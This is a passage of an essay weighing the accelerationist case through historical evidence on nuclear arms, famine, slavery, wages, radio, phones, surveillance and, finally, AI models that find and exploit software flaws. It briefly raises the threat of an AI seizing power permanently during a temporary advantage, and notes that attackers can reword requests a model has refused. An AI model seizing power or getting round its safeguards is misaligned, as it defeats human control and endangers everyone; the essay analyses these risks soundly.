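Kennedy was defending talks on a nuclear test ban, and said his prediction would come true "unless we are successful". A partial ban followed within months and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so it would be unfair to dismiss him as simply too pessimistic. His warning may have helped bring about the treaties, and so helped prevent the outcome he predicted.

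In 1957, American intelligence listed ten leading candidates for the bomb, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and expected Sweden to have one by about 1961. Many of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons decided not to, but how much credit the treaties deserve is disputed. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) reviews the research and finds no single explanation for this restraint. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, examined nine states and found that most of those that gave up the idea did so before ratifying the NPT. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons after joining it. Another study found that membership doesn't stop states from starting a weapons programme but does make them less likely to finish one.

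Solingen puts more weight on domestic politics, arguing that governments that want foreign trade and investment have more to lose by building a bomb. This fits Ukraine, which gave up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union while its economy was collapsing and it needed foreign capital. The argument fits Belarus poorly, because its leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought such weapons immoral and unnecessary, and a different leader might have kept them. Potter quotes Lawrence Scheinman's conclusion that the treaty was necessary but not sufficient. That seems about right, though there is little evidence that the treaty was necessary.

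The physics of nuclear weapons, which nobody chose, also helped. Making enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes a large industrial plant, which is expensive to build and difficult to hide. Only a few dozen governments can attempt it, and treaties and trade pressure can work on them. These measures would have been little use if people could make nuclear bombs at home, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

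Kennedy counted the countries with nuclear weapons, but the danger also depends on the number of warheads, which went on rising after 1963 to a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It is now about 12,200, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row.

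The world has also come close to using these weapons by mistake. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases since 1962 in *Too Close for Comfort* and conclude that the world has been lucky. In several of them, a technical fault or a breakdown in communication caused a false alarm (Taipei Times, 2014). In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction, although he could not be sure. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses* stresses that in some cases people had to go against established procedure to avoid using the weapons.

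The fact that 13 incidents passed without nuclear use is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose each incident had an independent 5% chance of leading to nuclear use. The chance of getting through all 13 would be about 51%. At 10% per incident it would be 25%, and at 1% it would be 88%. Someone who began by thinking the 1% and 10% figures equally likely should now put about 78% on the 1% figure, which still leaves about a 22% chance that the risk was 10% per incident. The true figures surely varied between incidents, and some of the 13 may never have come near to a launch.

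### The famines predicted for the 1970s

In the same decade, many experts expected mass starvation. William and Paul Paddock's *Famine 1975!* (1967) argued that the United States would not have enough food to save every hungry country and should stop sending food to India. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) began by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. There was some basis for the fear, since India's monsoon had failed in both 1965 and 1966 and American grain was feeding a large part of its population.

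By then, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed new wheat varieties in Mexico. Farmers can raise yields by adding fertiliser, but traditional wheat then grows tall and top-heavy and falls over. Borlaug's varieties had short, stiff stems that could hold up a heavier head of grain. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Similar rice varieties spread through Asia. Famines occurred in the 1970s, including a terrible one in Bangladesh, but none on the scale Ehrlich had predicted.

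The seeds could not have done this without fertiliser. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* attributes about half the nutrients in the world's crops by 2000 to the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. The seeds also needed irrigation and a government willing to import them against opposition and guarantee farmers a price. India had such a government, and American food aid kept people alive until the new crops were ready. The monsoon also happened to recover in 1967. Bangladesh's famine of 1974 shows how much institutions mattered. The economist Amartya Sen found that the country had more food per person that year than in the years around it. Floods had put rural labourers out of work and prices had jumped, so they could not afford to eat.

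Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the new varieties, crop yields in developing countries would have been roughly a fifth lower by 2000, and food prices at least a third higher. That would have meant much more hunger, though probably not India's collapse. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug called the gains a temporary success that could feed people for about three decades if population growth slowed.

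This is the accelerationists' best case, because the technology arrived and spread quickly and saved a great many lives. Like Andreessen's other examples, though, it overcame a problem caused by nature, not by other people. Pests do adapt a little, as fungi evolve to attack resistant wheat and insects to survive pesticides. The Bocconi essay calls this a "red queen effect", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place, and applies it to cybercriminals as well. But unlike fungi, which adapt by chance mutation, criminals can study a new defence and look for a way round it.

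### The cotton gin

A farming technology can also strengthen the worst people in a society. At the 1787 convention that drafted the American constitution, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut argued against interfering with the slave trade. According to James Madison's notes, he expected that as the population grew, poor labourers would become so plentiful that slaves would be useless, and that slavery "will not be a speck in our Country".

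Six years later, Eli Whitney built a machine to separate cotton fibre from its seeds. The cotton that grew well inland had seeds that clung to the fibre, and a person needed about a day to clean a pound of it by hand. Whitney wrote to his father in September 1793 that one man and a horse would now do more than fifty men with the old machines, and that this would put no class of people out of business. The machine did save labour in cleaning cotton.

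The work of cleaning cotton had limited how much planters could profitably grow. Once cleaning was cheap, they could profit from as much cotton as they could get people to plant and pick, and they used slaves for that work. American cotton production rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860, and the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 to nearly four million. Slave traders and migrating planters moved roughly a million enslaved people from the older states to new cotton lands to the south and west, separating many families.

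The gin was one of several causes. British mills provided the demand, the US government took the land from Native Americans, and planters bred cotton that was easier to pick. Above all, the law allowed planters to own the people who did the work. In a country of free farmers, the same machine would have made the farmers richer. Northern states, where slavery was less profitable, were passing laws to end it during the same decades.

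Cotton gave slaveholders the wealth and political power to defend slavery, and no individual planter had much to gain by freeing his workers. This arrangement was therefore an equilibrium in roughly the sense that accelerationists need, and it lasted about seventy years. It was ended by a civil war in which at least 620,000 soldiers died, not by better technology. The first practical machine for picking cotton did not come into wide use until the 1940s. Someone in 1800 who expected the good actors to prevail eventually would have been right about abolition, but most of the people enslaved at the time died before it came.

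### British wages in the industrial revolution

Much of the slave-grown cotton went to Lancashire, where factory owners grew rich while most workers did not. The economic historian Robert Allen compiled the standard figures in 2009. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen called the first period Engels' pause, because Friedrich Engels described the misery of Manchester's workers near the end of it.

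Wages grew by about 0.2% a year from 1780 to 1840, then by about 1.3% a year for the next sixty years. A child of ten in 1780 would have been seventy when wages began to grow faster, and few people lived that long. Workers whom the machines replaced fared worse than these averages. Handloom weavers had earned good money when mechanical spinning gave them cheap yarn, but they lost more than half their earnings within a generation, mostly before the power loom was widespread.

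The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson explain the recovery in *Power and Progress* (2023), where they argue that nothing about technology guarantees that workers will share in the gains. In their account, summarised in MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?*, entrepreneurs in the early decades pursued productivity nearly unchecked, in a country with little democracy where unions were illegal. Johnson says improvement required "a complete change in the institutional fabric of British society". Unions won legal rights, Parliament limited working hours and extended the vote, and workers gained the power to demand a share of the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson also think that technology changed direction, from early textile machines that mainly replaced workers to railways that created many new kinds of job.

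Allen's own explanation depends much less on politics. In his model, new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first. Capitalists reinvested the profits, and wages began to rise once there was enough capital for the growing workforce. The timing partly supports this explanation. Wages started to improve in the 1840s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions did not have secure legal status until 1871. The reforms probably did more to spread and protect the gains than to start them.

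Other historians dispute whether the pause happened. Gregory Clark's figures show wages rising earlier and faster, largely because he estimates prices differently. Charles Feinstein, whose wage series Allen used, found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Parish records and shop prices from 1800 are open to much dispute, but most estimates show pay lagging well behind output for several decades.

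There is also disagreement about what to compare those decades with. Econlib endorses the view that the right comparison is with the centuries before, when consumption per person hardly grew. England's population doubled between the 1780s and the 1840s, and in earlier centuries growth like that had pushed wages down, so on this view flat wages were an achievement. Britain was also at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which raised taxes and food prices, so some of the hardship would have happened without steam engines. This is a good reason not to blame machines for everything, but it does less to answer the complaint that the people producing the growing output saw little of it.

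Faster investment would have shortened the pause if wages stagnated because capital was scarce. But if the cause was workers' lack of votes and unions, faster mechanisation would have caused more of the losses before workers had any means to resist them.

### What a record written by survivors can show

The podcast *Pessimists Archive* collects old panics over the bicycle, the telephone and the novel, and its makers suggest that today's fears will look just as silly. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* replies that the success of one technology is no evidence about a different one, and that anyone could fill an "Optimists' Archive" with rosy predictions that failed. The article's own counterexamples, such as leaded petrol, were also chosen in hindsight. Famous cases can't show what proportion of technologies end well, because people remember spectacularly wrong predictions more than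 modest ones that came true, such as an engineer's expectation that a new pump would work slightly better.

The record also cannot include a disaster that kills everyone. If 1,000 worlds invented nuclear weapons and 500 destroyed themselves completely, historians in the other 500 would all find that their species had survived every danger so far. Historians in the surviving worlds would find the same if only one of the 1,000 had been destroyed. Near-accidents and disasters that leave survivors do get into the record, so the 13 nuclear cases are better evidence about the risk than the fact that people are still here.

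If accelerationists claim that new equilibria always favour good actors, the cotton gin is enough to prove them wrong, even in a biased sample. The sample can't show whether new equilibria usually favour good actors. But in each case that went well, people had to do a lot besides invent something. They negotiated treaties, shipped grain or won the vote, and some ignored an order or an alarm at the right moment.

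On step (c), British wages and American slavery show that a transition can outlast the people it harms, even when their descendants do well. They also show harm that later generations could stop but not undo. The Bocconi essay is optimistic about such harms because people have usually managed to fix the side effects of inventions, but it adds that the fixes are not automatic. Whoever causes the damage seldom pays for it, so regulators or courts have to force a change, and when the damage is global, governments have to agree with one another first. Governments did so for the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, agreeing to phase them out from 1987, some sixty years after chemists introduced them. There was still time to protect the ozone layer, but a missile launched by mistake would have reached a city in about half an hour.

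## Statistical studies of technology, war and political power

One way to avoid the bias in famous cases is to count every war, or compare every district in a country. Economists have done this for several technologies, mostly ones that carry information. The results bear mainly on step (b) of the accelerationist argument, that the good actors will hold the advantage. They suggest that the same technology can help an elected government, the people trying to destroy it, protesters or the police, and that much depends on who controls it.

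### Six centuries of war deaths

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) finds almost no long-run trend in the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and nuclear weapons. The rate varies widely from year to year, but it was about the same in 1640 as in 1940. Tabarrok concludes that technological revolutions rarely upset the balance between attack and defence, and that anyone who expects AI to do so needs strong evidence. He adds that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the world, and that reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

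He tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a tool that makes attacking easier also threatens the people who use it.

A flat death rate is some evidence for step (c), that the damage along the way will be bearable. But accelerationists also need technology to move the balance towards good actors, and if Tabarrok is right, technology doesn't change the balance.

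Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths don't measure the balance, which is between two particular opponents, usually over a particular territory. A country may fall quickly with few deaths when attack is easy, while strong defence may prolong a war and kill millions, as it did in the First World War. O'Keefe thinks territory might be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. Better administration must explain some of that growth, so territory isn't a clean measure of weapons either. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's post, pointed to cases where technology clearly changed how wars went. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could knock them down, as did machine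 guns and barbed wire until tanks arrived. If the death rate has no trend despite those changes, it is probably a poor measure of them.

The graph also uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 death per 100,000 people to 10 looks as big as a rise from 10 to 100. In a world of eight billion people, 1 per 100,000 is 80,000 deaths a year and 100 per 100,000 is eight million. O'Keefe agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this scale hides how large the swings are, although he also finds the lack of a trend interesting. A long-run average can hide them too. A century with 10 deaths per 100,000 every year has the same average as one with 1 per 100,000 for 95 years and 181 for the other five. The balance would not seem stable to people living through those five years, and a society conquered or wiped out during them would not benefit from the return to normal. O'Keefe makes this point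 about AI, which would need an advantage over humanity only long enough to seize power permanently.

He also thinks the worst wars are getting deadlier. By his reading of the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, and several have done so in each century since. A commenter suggested instead that local wars were always terrible but now happen together, which O'Keefe called a good point. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world total, whereas the two world wars involved much of the planet at once. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a war that involves everyone leaves few unharmed neighbours to help with the recovery.

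Some weapons are missing from the data because nobody has used or even built them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, also commenting on Tabarrok's post, mentioned Edward Teller's "backyard bomb", a nuclear weapon so large that nobody would need to carry it to the enemy. Gwern thinks such bombs are feasible and that governments have not built them because a sane government has no use for one. Perhaps only ten governments have ever been able to consider building one, so their restraint is weak evidence about what would happen if thousands of people had the choice.

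Tabarrok's explanation also works much better for states than for individuals. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease has nothing to defend. According to a further comment, fast-firing guns have greatly increased how many people a lone killer can shoot in a given time. Mass shootings kill far too few people to affect a series dominated by wars between armies. So the series is decent evidence that new weapons have not steadily raised the share of people who die in war, but it is poor evidence about who wins and almost no evidence about lone attackers.

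### German radio before and after Hitler took it over

Political power is easier to study than war in one respect, because a new technology usually reaches some places before others and governments count votes by place. Germany between 1928 and 1933 is an unusually good case, since control of the radio changed hands between elections.

German radio carried almost no politics until 1929. That year, nationalists including the Nazis forced a referendum against paying war reparations, and the government responded by broadcasting pro-government political news. It kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. Hitler, who had never been allowed to broadcast, became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. He spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

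Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared more than 900 districts, calculating the signal strength in each from the terrain and the power and position of the transmitters. Where reception was good, the Nazi vote grew more slowly between 1928 and 1930 but faster between November 1932 and March 1933. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won about 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. The 1933 difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

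The transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently regardless of radio, so Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations, religion and how each district had voted in 1924. They also checked the 1928 election, when radio was not yet political, and found no link between signal strength and the Nazi vote. In 120 checks of this kind, all on votes that political radio could not have affected, they found four links that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about six.

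The reversal is even more convincing, because a fixed difference between city and country would have pushed the results the same way both times. Another possible explanation is that Nazism caught on later in places with good reception, and so grew slowly there at first and quickly afterwards. The study partly answers this by showing that where reception improved between 1930 and 1932, the Nazi vote was lower than it would otherwise have been, so the effect does not depend only on comparing early and late converts.

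These effects are real but modest. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 43.9% in 1933, and the Depression contributed far more to that rise than radio did. By March 1933 the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings.

The democrats seem to have made better use of radio. Assuming four listeners for each radio licence, Adena and colleagues estimate that the broadcasts of 1930 persuaded about 37% of their audience not to vote for extremists, while those of early 1933 persuaded about 10% to vote for the Nazis. They warn against comparing the two figures too closely, since it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, and few of the poor workers whom the Nazis were courting owned a radio. But using radio better didn't help the democrats once they had lost control of it. If the government had hurried to build more transmitters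 in 1930 to protect democracy, it would have given Hitler a bigger audience three years later.

Controlling the radio did not guarantee success either. After the Nazis had consolidated power, people in places with a stronger signal sent more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and more of the Jewish residents there were deported in the years when deportation still relied largely on denunciations by neighbours. In towns with little history of antisemitism, a stronger signal had the opposite effect. Adena and colleagues judged that history partly by whether a town's residents had massacred Jews during the Black Death, nearly six centuries earlier. People who already disbelieved the propaganda seem to have thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it.

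### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Mobile phones, unlike radio, let people answer back and talk to each other, and optimists called them a "liberation technology" that would help citizens organise against bad governments. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) tested this across the whole of Africa from 1998 to 2012. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across, recorded when each got a phone signal, and counted the protests that news agencies reported there.

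Phone companies may well have built first in towns that were more likely to protest anyway. To get round this, Manacorda and Tesei used lightning, which damages phone equipment and so slowed the spread of coverage in areas with frequent storms. If lightning has no other connection with protest, then any difference in protest between stormy and calm areas must come from the phones. Economists call a factor used in this way an instrumental variable. The weak point of the method is always the assumption that there is no other connection, because lightning might also affect farming, say, or the electricity supply. Manacorda and Tesei found no link between lightning and protest in the years before there were any phones, which makes such a connection less likely.

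On average, phones had no effect on protest, and they increased it only when the economy was doing badly. When a country's growth rate fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in an area with full phone coverage than in one with none. The effect was larger in non-democracies and where the state controlled the traditional media.

Phones seem to have spread news of grievances and helped people coordinate. In survey data, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of fellow citizens who protested raised each person's own chance of protesting by about 6.5 points. Taken at face value, this means that if one extra person in a hundred decides to protest, 0.65 more will join, then about 0.42 more, and so on, until the total is nearly three. People with phones appeared to respond more strongly to what others were doing. In the survey, people in areas with phone coverage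 also said they themselves protested more in bad times, which eases the worry that phones only made protests more likely to reach the news.

Manacorda and Tesei measured how often people protested, but not whether they got what they wanted. Northern Africa's largest protests, the Arab Spring, came at the end of the period they studied, and in Egypt a military government was back in power by mid-2013. A technology can help citizens protest without leaving them better off in the long run.

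### Mobile internet and trust in government

The phones in that study mostly handled calls and text messages. The next generation, 3G, let people watch videos and use social media on the move. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with interviews of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. Over the decade, 3G reached another 39% of people in the average region, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

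Several checks suggest that 3G caused the fall in confidence. Confidence did not start dropping before the signal arrived. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can judge without the internet, did not change. The older phone networks had no effect. The results were similar when lightning was used to predict where 3G would spread slowly.

The effect did not appear in countries that censored the internet, although 3G brought more people online there too. It was strongest where the government controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone. It reversed in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, where 3G raised approval of the government. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their government corrupt. This is close to what an accelerationist would hope for, because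 people with a free internet found out more about their rulers, and honest governments gained approval.

European elections are harder to fit into that account. In 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies, the spread of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by about 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning the truth about corruption, the ordinary opposition should have benefited as well. Guriev and colleagues accept that information can't fully explain this, and they had no data to test how much false stories contributed. Populists in government also lost votes as 3G spread. So mobile internet seems to have hurt whoever held office, unless they were unusually honest. The European results might count as progress to someone who thinks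 the elites are the bad actors, though probably not to someone who wants stable democracies.

### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese local governments using about three million public contracts and 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. Police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area. Purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much something varies) for each standard deviation increase in unrest.

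Beraja and colleagues found that unrest also led to more technology purchases when it depended on the weather. They looked at the weather to rule out the possibility that fast-growing cities simply have more protests and also buy more technology. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can determine whether they also protest in a particular city, and the storm is unrelated to the police budget.

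It is harder to find out whether the cameras work, because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison might make it seem that the technology causes protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much good protest weather increased unrest in cities with more or less of the technology. The increase was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more of it, and at least half smaller where they also had many more high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect, so the result probably isn't just due to well-run cities buying more AI.

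This is the least secure of the estimates about political power. Unlike the weather, the amount of technology a city owns isn't random, and police forces that invest in it may also recruit more informers. The basic estimate is also imprecise, and its simplest version only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance.

The study also found that companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including software for ordinary commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression paid for new technology, which then made repression easier. Economists have usually expected autocracies to be bad at innovation because rulers fear change and may seize what inventors earn. Beraja and colleagues call the possible result an "AI-tocracy", an equilibrium in which innovation continues and the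 regime becomes more secure. They do not say that it is inevitable, or that China's stability rests mainly on AI. But if such an equilibrium exists, faster innovation would not undermine it and might well strengthen it.

Chinese police responded much faster than Schneier's account of police and new technology suggests. But they had a strong motive and companies were already selling the product, so this was closer to buying more of a familiar technology than to adopting a new one.

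A larger data set presented in August 2026 gives broadly similar results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* located surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared them with 136,330 protests in China. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone were not reliably linked to a city's total. In the most heavily watched places, there were fewer protests within about 200 metres of cameras, though some may have moved a few streets away. The likely reason is that cameras only make people careful about where they protest, while facial recognition lets police identify organisers and stop them beforehand. These findings are associations, because the study had no outside source of variation, such as the weather, to separate cause from coincidence.

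Even so, surveillance has not ended protest in China. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites records showing that public dissent has kept rising as digital control has deepened. In 2022, frustration with pandemic lockdowns grew into demonstrations that criticised the central leadership directly. This contradicts the other studies less than it seems to, because protests can increase even when surveillance prevents some of them. Suppose worsening grievances would raise a city's protests from 100 a year to 200, but facial recognition prevents a quarter of them. The city still has 150, more than before. The records do show that surveillance has not removed people's reasons for protesting, and Carrozza and colleagues think it may even add to them by reducing trust.

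*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) gives another reason control stays incomplete. A system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for acting. In a hypothetical city of a million people with 100 protest organisers, a system that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would flag 90 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people. Arresting them all would cause anger, but a stricter threshold would miss more organisers, so rulers may swing between strict and loose thresholds. The dilemma is much milder for a government willing to detain innocent people in large numbers, as China's did in Xinjiang.

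### Control and timing

Radio helped whoever ran the stations. Mobile internet hurt governments that left it open but had no effect on those that censored it, although the equipment was much the same. In each case, control seems to have mattered more than the device. Timing mattered as well, since mobile phones in Africa had an effect only during economic downturns, and the political effect of German radio reversed within weeks. This pattern comes from a few technologies that interested economists and produced good data, so it may not hold for weapons or medicines. But it counts against any claim that information technology naturally favours either citizens or tyrants.

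These methods also can't detect an effect that reaches everyone in a country, because they compare places that got a technology with places in the same country that didn't. If phones had helped to bring down a national government, people in areas without a signal would have had a new government too, and the comparison would have missed that effect. The studies are therefore much better at measuring local changes during a transition than at showing who is ahead in the new equilibrium that follows.

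Speed on its own looks less useful in this light, because a faster rollout gives more power to whoever is in control at the time and to whoever takes control later. The surveillance trade is a current example. According to *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. They show no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. The purchases tend to coincide with weakening institutions, though nobody has shown that they cause the weakening. Carrozza and colleagues worry more about these buyers than about China, which had a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy part of the same capability as a package.

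Governments that buy surveillance systems don't always plan to use them for repression, or at least don't say so. Yosr Jouini, who wrote about Algeria for a report covered by iAfrica, found that "smart city" systems introduced to fight crime and manage traffic had become mainly tools of the security forces. She fears that they will discourage protest, although nobody has measured this. Carrozza and colleagues add that once a country has connected facial recognition to its national identity database, the system is hard to remove even if the government that bought it loses power. The next government inherits it, as Hitler inherited the Weimar Republic's transmitters.

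## Software security since April 2026

Economists needed years of data to measure how radio and phones affected politics. Software security gives a quicker test because attackers and defenders are getting the same new tool within months of each other. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find unknown flaws in programs and work out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. The company's paper *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that such models will benefit defenders more than attackers "once the security landscape has reached a new equilibrium", but warns that the transition might be tumultuous.

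The forecast matches steps (a) and (b) of the accelerationist argument, with the people who write and run software as the good actors. It gives less support to step (c), that the damage along the way will be bearable. Step (d) is that going faster helps, but Anthropic kept the model off general sale, the opposite of what most accelerationists would advise. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might gain the advantage for a while if AI companies were careless about what they released. Their forecast has no date, so eight months can't refute it, but the record so far shows which defenders are gaining ground.

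### Why Anthropic expects defenders to win

Carlini and colleagues rely partly on the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes, which often point to security flaws. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would find flaws faster, and attackers did. But defenders could run fuzzers too, and the OSS-Fuzz project now uses them to test important open-source programs. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, makes a similar point about the easy-to-use hacking tools that spread in the 2000s, which serious defenders added to their own testing even as attackers used them.

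A fuzzer finds a crash, but somebody with rare skills then has to work out whether an attacker could use it, and the shortage of such people protected everyone else. Mythos Preview can also write the attack. Anthropic had written in March that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181, although the test left out some of the browser's protections. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a serious flaw in the evening and had a working attack the next morning.

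Anthropic did not train the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Because the same improvements help both attack and defence, it is hard to speed up only defence, which is what supporters of d/acc would like to do.

Their other reason for optimism is that developers can check code before they release it. Attackers normally have to wait for the release, so a flaw that the developer removes beforehand never enters the contest that Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled. This argument is better than the one from fuzzers because attackers can't copy the advantage of early access.

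However, checking new code does not make the code already in use any safer. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. If all new code were flawless from now on and the world replaced a tenth of its remaining old code every year, half of the old code would still be running after about six and a half years. A better model would shorten that time only if it made replacing old systems cheaper, which Carlini and colleagues think it can.

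Defenders could also lose the relative stability they have had. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the phrase "Digital Security Equilibrium" to explain why cyberspace has so far seen harm but not catastrophe. According to Computer Weekly, one reason for this equilibrium is that people who can use advanced code for bad purposes can normally also use it for good ones that offset the harm. Martin thinks AI puts this in question, and he worries most about new actors getting hold of powerful tools. Carlini and colleagues agree that the past twenty years were fairly stable. The old equilibrium was hardly good, since Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year, but people had learned to live with it.

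### A head start for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview, letting selected defenders use the model before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to about 200. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need tools this powerful.

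The same June announcement predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had already come close. Within weeks of the launch, its GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test AI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. By December the public could use a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which passes a much harder test than any Mythos Preview had passed in April. The head start therefore lasted less than eight months, and perhaps only a few weeks.

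Since then, defenders have depended on safeguards that stop public models from helping attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test set of attempts to bypass safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still reword a refused request and try again. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Safeguards also hinder defenders, who need to know whether a flaw is dangerous before they rush to fix it. Both companies therefore vet security professionals and give them less restricted models. In August, OpenAI divided its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the upper tier's model answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. The lower tier's model answered 2%, hardly more than the ordinary public model's 1.5%. In October,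 Anthropic reorganised its scheme into three tiers. Large security teams will probably find it easiest to qualify for the highest tiers, while the schools and clinics that most need help may not have a security team to apply.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures below come partly from a copy of this count by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after a program.

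| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Fixed, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws found by then. The comparable figure for November is 1.7%. A higher figure, 12%, excludes nearly 33,000 possible flaws that nobody had yet reported to the maintainers.

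Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number of reported but unfixed flaws nearly tripled, although the share fixed doubled. In the simple model of flaw discovery, defenders who fix less than half of the flaws they find give attackers more to use as both sides search harder. On these figures, open-source maintainers are far below half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because some of the November reports were only days old and Anthropic probably misses fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

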